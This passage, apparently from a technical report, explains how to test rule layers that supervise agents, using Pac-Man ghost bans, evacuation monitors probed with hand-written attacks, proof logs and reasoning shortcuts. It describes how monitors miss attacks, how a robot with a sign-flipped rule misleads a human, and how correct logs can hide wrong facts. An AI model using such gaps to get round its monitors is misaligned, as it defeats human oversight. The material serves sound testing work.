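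A high intervention rate can be misleading, as Mootz and colleagues' maze shows. They compared three filters that judge whether an action is safe, each using a different learned summary of camera images. These filters are learned classifiers rather than explicit rules, but the same counting problem applies. With each set to accept about 2% of hazards, the filters refused 30.2%, 31.8% and 16.1% of safe actions.

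About 16.8% of the logged actions were hazards. Combining these figures gives rough intervention rates of 42%, 43% and 30%. For the first two filters, about three in five refusals would block safe actions, compared with a little under half for the third. The extra interventions from the first two filters also kept the planner from reaching some goals. It reached 72% of the reachable goals without a filter, 39% and 32% with the first two, and 72% with the third. All three filters reduced wall collisions, from 37% of episodes to 1%, 0% and 6%.

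The first filter intervened more often than the third, but it accepted 15.3% of the hazards caused by the movable block in the maze, compared with 2.9% for the third. The first filter's summary of the camera image did not preserve the block's position, so its verdict was the same wherever the block was.

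## Removing or changing a single rule

When an agent refuses an action, its developers may cite one principle as the reason. Switching off the whole rule layer can't support that claim, because it removes every rule at once. The ban on eating ghosts, for example, consists of two rules, one for the blue ghost and one for the orange. The ablation showed that together they saved about 1.70 ghosts per game, but not what either would do alone.

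### Deleting one rule

Call the full norm base N and the rule under test r. The tester deletes r, keeps everything else, and makes three comparisons:

1. The permitted set. The reasoner runs again on the recorded facts with N without r. If it permits the same actions as before, r made no difference to this decision, and the test can stop there. The exception is an agent that also reads the reasons for a refusal, since those may have changed.
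2. The action. If the permitted set has changed, the policy chooses again from the new set.
3. The outcome. If the action has changed too, the tester replays both actions on copies of the world.

In the earlier position with a scared ghost to the north, deleting the ban allows the move north under either policy. Only the hungry policy chooses that move, and the ghost may still escape.

The first comparison is fast enough to run for every rule in every recorded decision. The Pac-Man reasoner seldom had more than 50 rules to process and took about 1.1 milliseconds, so deleting each of 50 rules in turn for 1,000 recorded decisions would take about a minute.

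Definitions and priorities are also worth deleting. *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (2024) explains a verdict by the norms that lead to it, the norms that defend it against counter-arguments, and the priority ordering. A test report should specify which kind of item the tester deleted. For example, deleting the definition that moving north counts as eating a ghost has the same effect on that move as deleting the ban on eating ghosts, but the ban still applies to every other direction.

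### Pac-Man without the orange ban

Neufeld and colleagues removed the ban on eating the orange ghost but kept the ban on eating the blue ghost. Each row covers 1,000 games played with the hungry policy.

| Bans in force | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.87 | 90.9% | 1,607.6 |
| Blue and orange | 0.023 | 0.020 | 90.7% | 1,209.9 |
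| Blue only | 0.00 | 0.79 | 89.3% | 1,343.8 |

Without the orange ban, Pac-Man ate about 40 times as many orange ghosts but no blue ones. If the deletion had damaged the layer generally, he would probably have eaten more ghosts of both colours. The average score rose by 134, close to the roughly 150 points per game that the extra ghosts are worth.

Pac-Man still ate slightly fewer orange ghosts than he did with no rules, perhaps because the ban on eating blue ghosts sometimes blocked his route to an orange one. The effect of deleting a rule can therefore depend on which other rules remain.

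Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, repeated the comparison with a different reasoner, DLV, and their own encoding of the rules. Dropping the ban on eating orange ghosts raised the number eaten per game from 0.018 to 0.788, while the number of blue ghosts eaten fell from 0.013 to 0.001. The effect is therefore unlikely to be specific to SPINdle, although the game and the type of agent were the same.

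Deleting a rule can also have no visible effect. Neufeld and colleagues added a rule that keeps Pac-Man away from places where he might be forced to eat a blue ghost. In 100 preliminary games with a less-trained agent, he ate one blue ghost without the rule and none with it, a difference that could easily be chance. In 1,000 games with the better-trained agent, he ate none with or without the rule. One of the risky places contains no food, so a well-trained agent gains little by going there. Neufeld and colleagues still see the rule as useful protection against rare cases, a benefit that a deletion test on ordinary games can't assess.

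### When rules interact

The Pac-Man result is easy to interpret because each ban covers a different ghost. Many norm bases contain rules that overlap or override one another. Di Florio, Governatori and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Normative Explanations*, give a small example about who may engage in credit activities:

- The default ban forbids everyone from doing so.
- The licence rule allows it for people with a credit licence, and overrides the default ban.
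- The disqualification rule forbids it for disqualified people, and overrides the licence rule.
- The insolvency rule disqualifies anyone who is insolvent.

A fifth rule covers employees of a licensed firm and doesn't apply here. The table shows the verdict for two insolvent people after various deletions.

| Rules deleted | Insolvent, with a licence | Insolvent, no licence |
|---|---|---|
| None | Forbidden | Forbidden |
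| Default ban | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Licence rule | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Disqualification rule | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Disqualification rule and default ban | Allowed | Not forbidden |
| Disqualification rule and licence rule | Forbidden | Forbidden |

For the person with a licence, the disqualification rule defeats the licence rule, and the reasoner's log marks the licence rule as defeated. Deleting the disqualification rule lets the licence rule take effect, so the activity is allowed. Deleting the licence rule as well lets the default ban take effect, so the activity is forbidden again. A tester who compared only the full norm base with this last version would see the same decision and might conclude that neither deleted rule mattered.

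For the person without a licence, the default ban and the disqualification rule both forbid the activity. Deleting either rule alone doesn't change the decision because the other still applies, so each appears to have no effect when tested separately.

Deletion can also overstate a rule's contribution. For the person with a licence, the verdict needs both the insolvency rule and the disqualification rule, so deleting either one lifts the ban. Each rule then appears responsible for the whole ban, and adding the two effects would count it twice.

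Deleting the priority of the disqualification rule over the licence rule leaves the two in conflict, so the logic reaches neither conclusion. A system that permits whatever it can't prove forbidden, such as the Pac-Man supervisor, would then permit the activity even though the reasoner hadn't established that the licence allows it.

Philosophers of causation are familiar with such problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), decades of debate have cast doubt on any simple analysis of causation as "without this, that would not have happened".

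Overlap may also be common in practice. *A Random Rule Model* (2026) uses a library of 12 behavioural rules to explain how people choose between options. On average, about 9.5 rules were active in each choice, and 5.8 of them favoured the option that most people chose. Only 0.16% of choices were enough to identify a single decisive rule. These are not moral rules, but if the rules in a norm base overlapped to a similar degree, most single deletions would look harmless.

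### Finding the smallest sets of rules

One solution is to look for sets of rules that are sufficient for the verdict. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) does this with the NESS test from legal theory, which counts a condition as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. For the insolvent person without a licence, the default ban is sufficient alone, and the disqualification and insolvency rules are sufficient together. All three rules therefore count as causes, even though deleting any one of them would not change the verdict.

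Searching for the smallest sets of rules that still give the verdict needs some care when rules can override one another. If the tester keeps only the default ban, the activity is forbidden for the person with a licence. Restoring the licence rule reverses that verdict, so the default ban can't explain it, even though the ban looks sufficient on its own.

*Strong Inconsistency in Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2017) solves the corresponding problem for contradictions. It counts a subset of a knowledge base as strongly inconsistent only if every larger set within that knowledge base is also inconsistent. Applied to verdicts, a set of rules H is sufficient only if

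every set H′ with H ⊆ H′ ⊆ N gives the same verdict

By this definition, the person with a licence has one smallest sufficient set, containing the disqualification and insolvency rules. The person without a licence has two such sets, one with those same two rules and one with only the default ban.

These sets also show which deletions would lift the ban. The tester has to remove at least one rule from every smallest sufficient set, but no more rules than necessary, because extra deletions can bring another ban back into effect. For the person with a licence, removing either the disqualification rule or the insolvency rule is enough. For the person without one, the tester has to remove the default ban and one of those two rules. The 2017 paper proves the equivalent result for contradictions, and the same argument applies to verdicts.

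*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) measures shared influence by giving each factor a degree of responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends directly on that factor. In an election won 11–0, five votes have to change before any one of the winner's remaining votes is decisive, so each of the original 11 voters has a responsibility of 1/6. Two bans that each suffice for a refusal get 1/2 each. The number depends on how the norm base is written, because if it contains five copies of the same ban, each copy gets only 1/5.

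A set that is sufficient for one decision may not be sufficient for the next. The default ban explains the verdict for the person without a licence, but not if that person gets one. The explanation from insolvency and disqualification holds whatever other relevant facts emerge, so Di Florio and colleagues call it stable. They show that checking stability is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

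Testing every subset also quickly becomes infeasible. With 50 rules and 1.1 milliseconds per test, testing every subset for one decision would take about 39,000 years, while testing all 1,225 pairs would take just over a second. A practical approach is to test single rules and pairs first, then search larger subsets of the rules relevant to the verdict, including any defeated rules, because a deletion might revive them.

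### Removing kinds of rules in the evacuation study

Kekatos and colleagues tested their medical-evacuation layer with every combination of its spatial, temporal and text monitors switched on. Each monitor applies several rules, so the test can show the effect of a group of rules but not of a single rule. The table shows how many of the nine hand-written attacks got through.

| Monitors in use | Attacks let through |
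|---|---|
| None | 9 (100%) |
| Spatial only | 7 (78%) |
| Temporal only | 7 (78%) |
| Text only | 7 (78%) |
| Spatial and temporal | 5 (56%) |
| Temporal and text | 4 (44%) |
| Spatial and text | 3 (33%) |
| All three, presumed violations go to an operator | 1 (11%) |
| All three, presumed violations refused | 0 (0%) |

None of these combinations refused a harmless sequence. The last two rows differ because of one attack, in which only a word-list match indicated that the record was sensitive. The default setting refers such a presumed violation to a human operator, which the study counts as an attack let through.

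How important each monitor looks depends on whether the tester adds it to an empty layer or removes it from the full one. Each monitor stops two attacks when added alone, so all three look equally useful. With the full layer in its default setting, removing the spatial monitor lets through three more attacks, removing the temporal monitor two more, and removing the text monitor four more. These add up to nine, although the full layer stops only eight. Averaging each monitor's contribution over all six orders in which a tester could add them gives about 2.7 attacks for the spatial monitor, 2.2 for the temporal one and 3.2 for the text one, which add up to eight apart from rounding.

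The text monitor has the largest share partly because some of the other monitors' rules depend on its labels, so removing it also disables those rules. When Kekatos and colleagues supplied the labels separately, the spatial and temporal monitors each caught an attempt to purge the last copy of a record, so removing only one of them would not let that attack through.

Nine cases are too few for precise percentages. The 95% Wilson interval for seven out of nine is 45% to 94%. The pattern also holds in the larger sample of generated scenarios, where single monitors missed between 71.4% and 85.4% of violations and the best pair missed 27.7%. But the researchers designed the attacks around their own rules, and other attacks might need a different combination.

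Deleting individual rules would have left some of them untested. The temporal monitor requires both a clearance and a launch authority before take-off, but no attack in the hand-written cases left out either one. Deleting either requirement would therefore have changed nothing in this test, even if the requirement is useful in service.

### Changing a rule instead of deleting it

A tester can also replace a rule and check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. Vanderelst and Winfield did this with their Ethical Layer in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), using a guessing game. A robot standing in for a human had to choose between two buttons without knowing which was correct. The assistant robot, which had the layer, knew the answer and could do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either one.

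The layer scores where the human and the assistant would end up. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) give the formula in an earlier version of the paper:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the final distance in metres from the wrong button. Someone who ends up on the wrong button scores 0.08, and someone a metre or more away scores nearly 1. The helpful assistant chooses the option with the highest score for the human. Changing one line makes it maximise its own score instead, or the negative of the human's score.

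| Score to maximise | Human heads for the correct button | Human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|
| The human's | The assistant does nothing | It points to the correct button, and the human switches |
| The assistant's own | It walks to the correct button and blocks the human | It walks to the correct button and leaves the human to choose wrongly |
| The human's, with a minus sign | It points to the wrong button, and the human switches | It does nothing |

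The minus sign explains the last row. If the human is heading for the correct button, doing nothing now scores about −1 and pointing to the wrong button scores −0.08, so the assistant misleads the human. If the human is already heading for the wrong button, doing nothing scores −0.08, and no other option scores higher.

Changing a rule gives stronger evidence than deleting it because the tester can work out the new behaviour in advance from the new rule. After a deletion, the tester can predict only that the agent will do whatever it would have done without the rule. The agent's behaviour might also change because the deletion disabled a definition that other rules needed, or because the agent no longer faced interruptions of any kind. Neither would explain an assistant that helps, competes or misleads according to the line in its code.

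However, the robot experiment was an easy case because the assistant started with no goal of its own, so the layer didn't have to override a learned policy. The published traces also show only three runs of each situation.

Hatschka and colleagues tested changed rules on a Pac-Man agent with a learned policy. Their "weak vegan" norm base gives the blue ghost the highest protection, permits eating orange ghosts once Pac-Man has eaten any ghost, and requires him to stop for one move after eating one. Compared with the plain ban on eating ghosts, the number of blue ghosts eaten per game fell from 0.013 to 0.002, and the number of orange ghosts rose from 0.018 to 0.043. Both results fit the new rules, but the two norm bases differ in several ways, so the test can't show which difference was responsible.

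Researchers can also test a changed rule on a single recorded decision. Neufeld and colleagues took a game position in which every available move broke the ban on eating ghosts, and added a rule that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, he must be standing still. The layer then recommended only stopping, because moving east or west would break both rules.

Changing the object of a rule makes a clear test. If the tester keeps the ban on eating orange ghosts instead of the ban on eating blue ones, Pac-Man should eat many blue ghosts and almost no orange ones. Numerical limits allow finer predictions. In one evacuation example, the rule requires a landing zone to be at least four kilometres from a threat if no terrain masks it, and the layer rejects a site three kilometres away. If the tester gradually lowers the limit, the layer should stop rejecting the site when the limit passes three kilometres.

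The tester should also rewrite the rule without changing its meaning and check that behaviour stays the same. Other rules can interfere with this test too. *Strong Inconsistency in Nonmonotonic Reasoning* gives the example of "c" and "c unless b", which produce the same result on their own but different results when another rule establishes b. The tester therefore has to compare the original and the rewrite within the full norm base.

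Altering a rule is especially useful when the policy already complies with it. The safe Pac-Man avoids ghosts with or without the ban, so deleting it has little effect. If the tester instead bans a corridor that Pac-Man normally uses and he then stays out of it, the layer clearly can control him. But showing that the original ban changed any of his decisions still requires the deletion test, along with a search for other rules that could have produced the same verdict.

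## Reading proofs and rule-firing logs

Deletion tests show which rules matter to a decision, but the tester must first choose which rules to delete. The firing log and the proof narrow that choice. The log records what happened to each rule, and the proof contains the rules that led to the verdict. Both are easy to over-interpret because they cover only the reasoner's work, not what the policy would have done without it.

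### One log, line by line

Neufeld and colleagues publish the formulas that their Pac-Man supervisor passes to the theorem prover SPINdle. In plain English, the record for the earlier position, with a scared ghost two cells to the north, looks like this:

| Line | Content | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pac-Man is at column 2, row 3 | Fact |
| 2 | The ghost is at column 2, row 5 | Fact |
| 3 | The ghost is scared | Fact |
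| 4 | If lines 1 and 2 hold, the ghost is in range to the north | Definition, no exceptions |
| 5 | Pac-Man must not eat the ghost | Prohibition, exceptions possible |
| 6 | If a scared ghost is in range to the north and eating it is forbidden, moving north is forbidden | Definition, exceptions possible |
| 7 | Moving north is forbidden | Conclusion |

The supervisor writes a new line 4 at every step, only for the positions that currently hold, because this is faster than giving SPINdle every possible combination in advance. Definitions for other positions are therefore absent from the log, rather than listed as rules that failed.

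Line 5 has no conditions, so it applies at every step of every game, even when the ghosts are at the other end of the maze. Counting how often the ban fired would therefore give 100% of decisions under any policy.

Line 6 forbids moving north if eating the ghost is forbidden, because moving north counts as eating the ghost. SPINdle stores this rule among the obligations, although it is really a definition of what counts as eating, so anyone who counts the "obligation" rules in such a log will overestimate the number of moral rules at work.

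The reversal is necessary. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) shows that if the designer writes the definition the natural way round, as "moving north counts as eating", the ban on eating still applies, but the reasoner can't derive a ban on moving north from it. The supervisor checks only for bans on moves, so it leaves north on the list. The log would then show an active prohibition that the agent could still break.

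SPINdle writes line 7 as +∂O ¬North. The plus sign means SPINdle found a proof, ∂ means the proof allows exceptions, O stands for obligation and ¬ for "not". For a harmless move east, the log has −∂O ¬East, which means no proof of a ban exists. The supervisor treats this as permission, although it is only the absence of a prohibition.

Comparing the rules in a log with their published description can reveal discrepancies. According to the 2022 paper, a ghost is in range to the north if it is one step from the cell that Pac-Man would enter. Read literally, this excludes a ghost in that cell. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the first account of the supervisor, by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, gives the range as "one or fewer" steps. A violation report in the 2022 paper treats a move onto an adjacent ghost as forbidden, so the software evidently uses the broader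 definition.

### Applicable, defeated and discarded

SPINdle marks each rule as *applicable*, *discarded* because its conditions don't hold, or *defeated* by an exception or a stronger rule.

The "all-or-nothing" norm base, which lets Pac-Man eat any ghost once he has eaten one, produces all three. With a scared ghost in range to the north, the statuses are:

| Rule | Before he has eaten a ghost | Afterwards |
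|---|---|---|
| Ban on eating ghosts | Applicable | Defeated |
| Permission to eat ghosts after a violation | Discarded | Applicable |
| Definition that extends the ban to moving north | Applicable | Discarded |
| Verdict on moving north | Forbidden | Permitted |

The definition is discarded in the second column even though the ghost is still scared and in range. The definition requires that eating the ghost be forbidden, and because of the permission, that condition no longer holds. A rule may therefore be discarded because of another rule and not because of anything in the maze.

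A proof also includes the rules that lose. To establish a ban, SPINdle needs an applicable rule in favour of it and must show, for every opposing rule, either that the rule's conditions fail or that a stronger rule beats it. A log that keeps only the rules that fired omits how the opposing rules were answered, so readers can't use it to check whether the reasoner overlooked an exception.

### How the supervisor uses the log to choose the lesser evil

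When every move is forbidden, the supervisor uses the log to rank the moves. For each one, it tells SPINdle to assume that the move is obligatory. Any rule that forbids the move now contradicts an assumed fact, and SPINdle marks it as defeated. The supervisor then calculates

score = number of rules applied − number of rules defeated

and passes on the moves with the highest score. Discarded rules don't count. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from Kumārila, an Indian philosopher of the seventh century, who discussed what to do when commands in the Vedas conflict. His principle prefers the norm that conflicts with the fewest others. The ranking took 45.6 milliseconds on average, about 40 times as long as an ordinary verdict.

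Suppose Pac-Man can stop, go east or go west. A scared blue ghost next to him means he must not stop or go east, and a scared orange ghost means he must not go west. Each move has one rule that forbids it. All the other rules apply whichever move the supervisor tries, so we can leave them out of the comparison.

| Move tried | Applied | Defeated | Score | Score if each rule about the blue ghost has a copy |
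|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| East | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| West | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 − 1 = 3 |

With one rule per move, the scores tie and the policy chooses, but with the copies, the supervisor recommends only west. All three moves are forbidden either way, so the copies change what Pac-Man does without changing any verdict. Neufeld deliberately adds a copy of a rule to give it priority over another.

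The score counts rules and ignores how serious each violation is. It also depends on how the designer has divided a norm into rules, so Neufeld could not prove in general that the top-scoring move breaks the fewest norms. A second version of the reasoner fixes this by assuming that Pac-Man has made the move, then counting the obligations he would have failed to meet. Neufeld proves that this version always finds the moves with the fewest violations. Copying a rule has no effect on it, because two identical rules create only one obligation. However, this version has to run SPINdle once for every available move, even when some moves are permitted.

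### What the violation reports revealed

Whenever the supervisor finds no permitted move, it saves a time-stamped report with the available moves and each character's position. Neufeld and colleagues read these reports to find out why Pac-Man still ate ghosts under the full ban. Nearly all of them showed the first of the two traps described earlier, with a scared ghost on either side of him. The other trap, the dead end, occurred once in two thousand games. The reports show that Pac-Man had no permitted move left by the time he ate a ghost, which an ablation can't show because it gives only the number of ghosts eaten.

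A third case turned up in a preliminary test of 100 games in which only the blue ghost was protected. Pac-Man ate one blue ghost, and the records showed how this could happen without breaking any rule. Pac-Man and the ghost move into a power pellet's cell at the same time. The game makes the ghost scared as soon as Pac-Man has moved, then determines which one eats the other. When the supervisor checked the move, the ghost wasn't scared yet, so the definition of eating didn't cover it. The facts in the log were true and the reasoning was valid, but the ghost's state changed after the check.

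The two papers on the supervisor classify this event differently. The first calls it a violation and compares it to an unethical act by someone who cannot recognise it as unethical. The later one says that, strictly speaking, Pac-Man broke no norm. Either view is defensible, but a tester has to choose one before counting violations.

The case also shows why violation reports can't replace a separate count of harm. The supervisor files a report when no permitted move exists, and here one existed, so it filed none. Because the definitions are cautious, Pac-Man can also be in a trap and trigger a report without eating a ghost, if the ghost wanders off.

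### Why a rule can fire and change nothing

The firing of a rule shows that its conditions held, whereas the but-for test asks whether the agent would have acted differently without it. The ban on eating ghosts is an extreme case, since it fires at every step. But even line 7 of the log, the specific ban on moving north, may have had no effect. As earlier examples showed, the policy may have preferred another move anyway, or another rule may forbid the same move. There are two further possibilities:

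- The move was impossible. If there is a wall to the north, the supervisor ignores any conclusion about moving north.
- Every move is forbidden and the scores tie. The supervisor then returns the whole list, and the policy chooses exactly as it would have without a supervisor.

In the last case, the log shows a ban on every move and a violation report, yet the layer has no influence on the decision. A tester who measured control by the number of fired rules would rank such decisions among the most controlled.

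A log is still useful for identifying rules that didn't affect a verdict. If the reasoner discarded a rule because the facts didn't meet its conditions, and the lesser-evil ranking wasn't needed, deleting the rule can't change that verdict. Defeated rules need more care because they can take effect once another rule is removed, as in the example of the insolvent person with a credit licence.

### Explanations in other systems

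Since the 1970s, programs have explained their output by displaying the rules they used. MYCIN, developed at Stanford University, used several hundred rules to diagnose bacterial infections and recommend drugs. When it requested a test result, the doctor could type "why" to see the rule it was evaluating. After it reached a conclusion, the doctor could type "how" to see the rules that had produced it.

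William Clancey, a computer scientist who tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, argued in 1983 that these answers left out the reasons for the rules. One rule advised against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bones and teeth and can permanently stain the teeth. A doctor who knows this can judge when a child is ill enough to justify the risk, but MYCIN could only repeat the rule. Another rule checked that a patient was over 17 before it considered alcoholism. The age condition was partly meant to stop the program from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic, but in the explanation it looked like medical evidence.

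Clancey's criticism also applies to Pac-Man's log. The log includes the definition that counts moving north as eating the ghost, but not the designers' reason for it, which was to forbid any move that might lead to eating a ghost. Someone who reads only the log could conclude that Pac-Man would certainly have eaten the ghost by moving north.

Logic programs can present the same kind of explanation as a tree, with the conclusion at the top, the rule that produced it underneath, and that rule's conditions below, down to the basic facts. A system that works backwards from a question, such as s(CASP), can keep the tree it builds during its search. Most solvers for answer-set programs, the type of program Hatschka and colleagues used for their Pac-Man agent, return only a list of statements that are true together. Tools such as xclingo then construct a tree from that list. This tree may be a valid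 proof, but it doesn't record the steps the solver took.

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, built logging into the ethical layer of a small humanoid robot. They started from Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's proposal for an "ethical black box", a robot's equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would store sensor data and the state of the control system. Bremner and colleagues argue that investigators also need to see how the robot got from the data to its decision. They also want outsiders to have access to the recordings. The manufacturers of some partly automated cars let only their own experts read them.

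About once a second, the layer simulates the available options and chooses one by a version of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, in which the robot protects humans first, then obeys them, then protects itself. The log holds the robot's beliefs, the rule it executed, the predicted results of each option, the comparisons between options and the final choice. Readers need the comparisons to see why the robot chose a particular task. The rule's name explains very little, because the layer chooses tasks with only two rules, one for when the human is close to danger and one for when the human isn't.

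Two of the five published trials show how informative the full log is. In both, a second robot playing the human stands still, and the ethical robot's goal is a dangerous object. In the first trial, the robot set this goal itself. The log records that the dangerous object is too risky and a safe one isn't, and the robot goes to the safe one. In the second trial, the human has ordered the robot to go to the dangerous object. The log now includes a belief that there is an order. Only the dangerous object satisfies the order, so the layer selects it without comparing the risks to the robot, and the robot goes there. Since the trials differ only in who set the goal, the entry that reversed the decision is easy to find.

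Two other trials are harder to compare because two things changed between them. When the human was walking towards danger, the robot considered three interception points and chose the first, which kept it furthest from the danger. It chose the second after Bremner and colleagues added a rule that favours a longer wait at the meeting point, but they had also reduced the distance that counts as dangerous from 1.5 metres to 1 metre. The logs show that both changes mattered. The rule protecting the robot's own safety has priority, and at 1.5 metres it favoured the first point. Reducing the distance to 1 metre made both points safe enough for the new rule to decide between them. These are single trials that Bremner and colleagues chose as representative, so they illustrate the reasoning but can't show how often it works.

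The provenance records of Kekatos and colleagues separate the conditions that bring a rule into force from those that break it. When the evacuation layer stops the medical aircraft carrying ammunition at the forward line, the record lists the time-based and text monitors as having detected the violation, and the aircraft's position as the condition that made the rule relevant. Without this distinction, crossing the line would itself look like an offence. In the hand-written cases, a third of refusals relied on evidence from two or more monitors. Such detailed reasons might also help an attacker get round the rules. Kekatos and colleagues tested this and found no effect, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

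GRACE can justify a verdict by giving the reasons behind it, for instance that a foreseeable risk of harm outweighs privacy, but this justification covers only which actions are permitted. In the example where the patient pleads with the therapy assistant not to intervene, the rules can explain why both options were permitted, but not why the assistant chose one of them.

### Four checks on a log

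A tester should first establish that the program wrote the log while it was deciding, not afterwards. SPINdle assigns its statuses during the proof, and the supervisor's lesser-evil score depends on them. By contrast, a language model asked why it refused a request generates new text that may have little to do with the process that led to the refusal. One way to check is to halt the agent after the verdict but before the action. If the log entry is already there, the explanation at least can't have been adapted to the outcome.

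The next check is to derive the verdict again from the logged facts. Neufeld designed the violation reports for this purpose. Each report contains what the agent sent to the supervisor and what it got back, so a tester can resubmit the position and inspect the full list of rules and conclusions. The tester should compare the statuses as well as the verdict, because a different proof can lead to the same ban. The tester also needs to save the program that generates the definitions, because rules like line 4 exist for only one step and aren't in any stored norm base.

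The third check compares the verdict with the action that the environment recorded. If the log lists north as forbidden and Pac-Man goes north, either the layer had no permitted move or the verdict never reached the controls. With physical robots, the match is only approximate. Bremner and colleagues found that their robot met the human from the side instead of at the planned point because the walking times in its simulation were wrong. The robot still prevented the harm, but its path differed from the logged prediction.

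Finally, a tester can run a second reasoner on the same record. Kekatos and colleagues exported the 18 hand-written evacuation sequences, which contain 32 points in time, and gave their time-based rules to two independent engines, MonPoly and DejaVu. Their own monitor had found violations at six of these points. MonPoly found exactly the same six. DejaVu found five, missing an urgent casualty whose flight had all its clearances but left after the one-hour limit. The basic version of DejaVu's language can express that one event must come before another, but not how long before, so DejaVu received a rule without the time limit and applied that rule correctly. When two engines disagree, the tester should check whether they were given the same rule before looking for a mistake in either.

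The exercise also exposed an error in the export, which had put an event in the wrong place. But the agreement between the engines is limited evidence. If an engine finds six violations out of six, the 95% Wilson interval for its detection rate has a lower bound of 61%. Two of the six formulas never fired, because no attack violated them. The comparison covered only the time-based rules, while the spatial and text rules ran only on the researchers' own code. All the engines used the same exported facts, so an error in those facts would have affected them equally.

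Even a log that passes all four checks covers only the decisions the agent has faced. Bremner and colleagues therefore also used a model checker, a program that works through every possible combination of inputs, to prove that their layer always follows its version of Asimov's laws. Checking each law took less than a minute with two tasks to choose from (1,192 states) and between 64 and 76 hours with three (1.7 million states). To make the three-task case manageable, they had to assume that if one task is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is also better than the third.

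### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, a category that includes uses in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify situations in which the system might pose a risk or has been substantially modified, and must support monitoring by the provider and the organisation that uses the system. Other articles require the provider and that organisation to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

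The requirements are more specific for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 doesn't mention rule statuses, proofs or the action the system would have taken without its rules. A company could therefore keep the required records without being able to show that its rule layer changed any decisions.

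The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, at the latest. The dates for a particular system depend on the amended text in force, so a developer should check the current consolidated version of the Act.

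## Why a correct proof can rest on a wrong fact

Recomputing a verdict can't catch a mistake in the logged facts. In a car or a robot, those facts usually come from a trained network that turns camera images into symbols such as "pedestrian" or "red light". The link between a symbol and the world is called its *grounding*.

A network can learn a wrong grounding that still leads the rules to the right answer. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) calls this a *reasoning shortcut*. An agent with a reasoning shortcut can pass tests of its behaviour and of its rule layer even though its proofs start from false statements.

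### A car that stops for the wrong reason

Their main example is a simplified version of BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam images. The car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise it may go. Suppose the network has swapped the two symbols, so it outputs "red light" for a pedestrian and "pedestrian" for a red light.

| In front of the car | Facts from a correct network | Facts from the swapped network | Verdict from either |
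|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | None | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Pedestrian | Red light | Stop |
| Red light only | Red light | Pedestrian | Stop |
| Both | Both | Both | Stop |

The verdicts agree in every row because the rules treat the two symbols alike. The rows cover every possible combination, so even an exhaustive road test would not reveal the error.

When a pedestrian steps out, the swapped system's log contains the fact that there is a red light, the rule that cars must stop at red lights, and the conclusion that this car must stop. The proof is valid, and a second reasoner would confirm it. The only error is the fact about the red light, which no rule produced. An investigator who read the log without seeing the image would conclude that the car had stopped at a red light.

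Marconato and colleagues point out that formal verification has the same weakness. A proof that the car always stops for pedestrians shows only that it stops whenever the network applies the symbol "pedestrian", and this network applies that symbol to red lights.

### Why ablation and intervention counts can't reveal the error

Let x be a situation, f\*(x) the facts that a correct network extracts from it, and f(x) the facts from the faulty network. Let β be the function that takes a set of facts and returns the rules' verdict. Suppose that

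β(f(x)) = β(f\*(x)) for every situation x in the test

With the layer on, the policy receives the same verdict from either system, so it takes the same action. With the layer off, the extracted facts don't affect the action, so it is again the same. The but-for test therefore gives the same result for both systems at every decision, and their intervention counts are equal.

The argument extends to closed-loop runs. If both systems take the same first action and the random draws match, they reach the same second situation, where their actions again match, and so on. An ablation therefore has the same measured effect on both.

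In an invented example, a tester logs 1,000 decisions, of which 100 involve only a pedestrian and 150 only a red light. Without the rule layer, the policy would have driven on in 15 of the pedestrian cases and 25 of the red-light cases. The layer therefore intervenes 40 times, a rate of 4%, whichever network supplies the facts. With the correct network, the log lists 15 interventions under the pedestrian rule and 25 under the red-light rule. With the swapped network, these numbers are reversed. But a tester who has only one of the logs can't tell which network was used.

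The argument applies only if the policy doesn't use the extracted facts itself or read the reasons for a refusal. A language model told to stop for a red light might plan differently from one told to stop for a pedestrian.

It also doesn't cover deleting a single rule, because that changes β. If the tester deletes the red-light rule, the swapped car still stops at red lights but no longer stops for pedestrians. This would be obvious on a simulated road, but if the tester only reruns the reasoner on recorded facts, the result will look correct.

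The argument is the same whether the wrong facts come from a camera with a swapped cable or from a language model that misreads a document.

### The same network in an ambulance

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) imagine reusing the car's network in an autonomous ambulance. The designers add a rule that lets the ambulance pass red lights in an emergency, but the ambulance must still stop for pedestrians.

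| In front of the ambulance, in an emergency | Correct network | Swapped network |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Go |
| Red light only | Go | Stop |
| Both | Stop | Stop |

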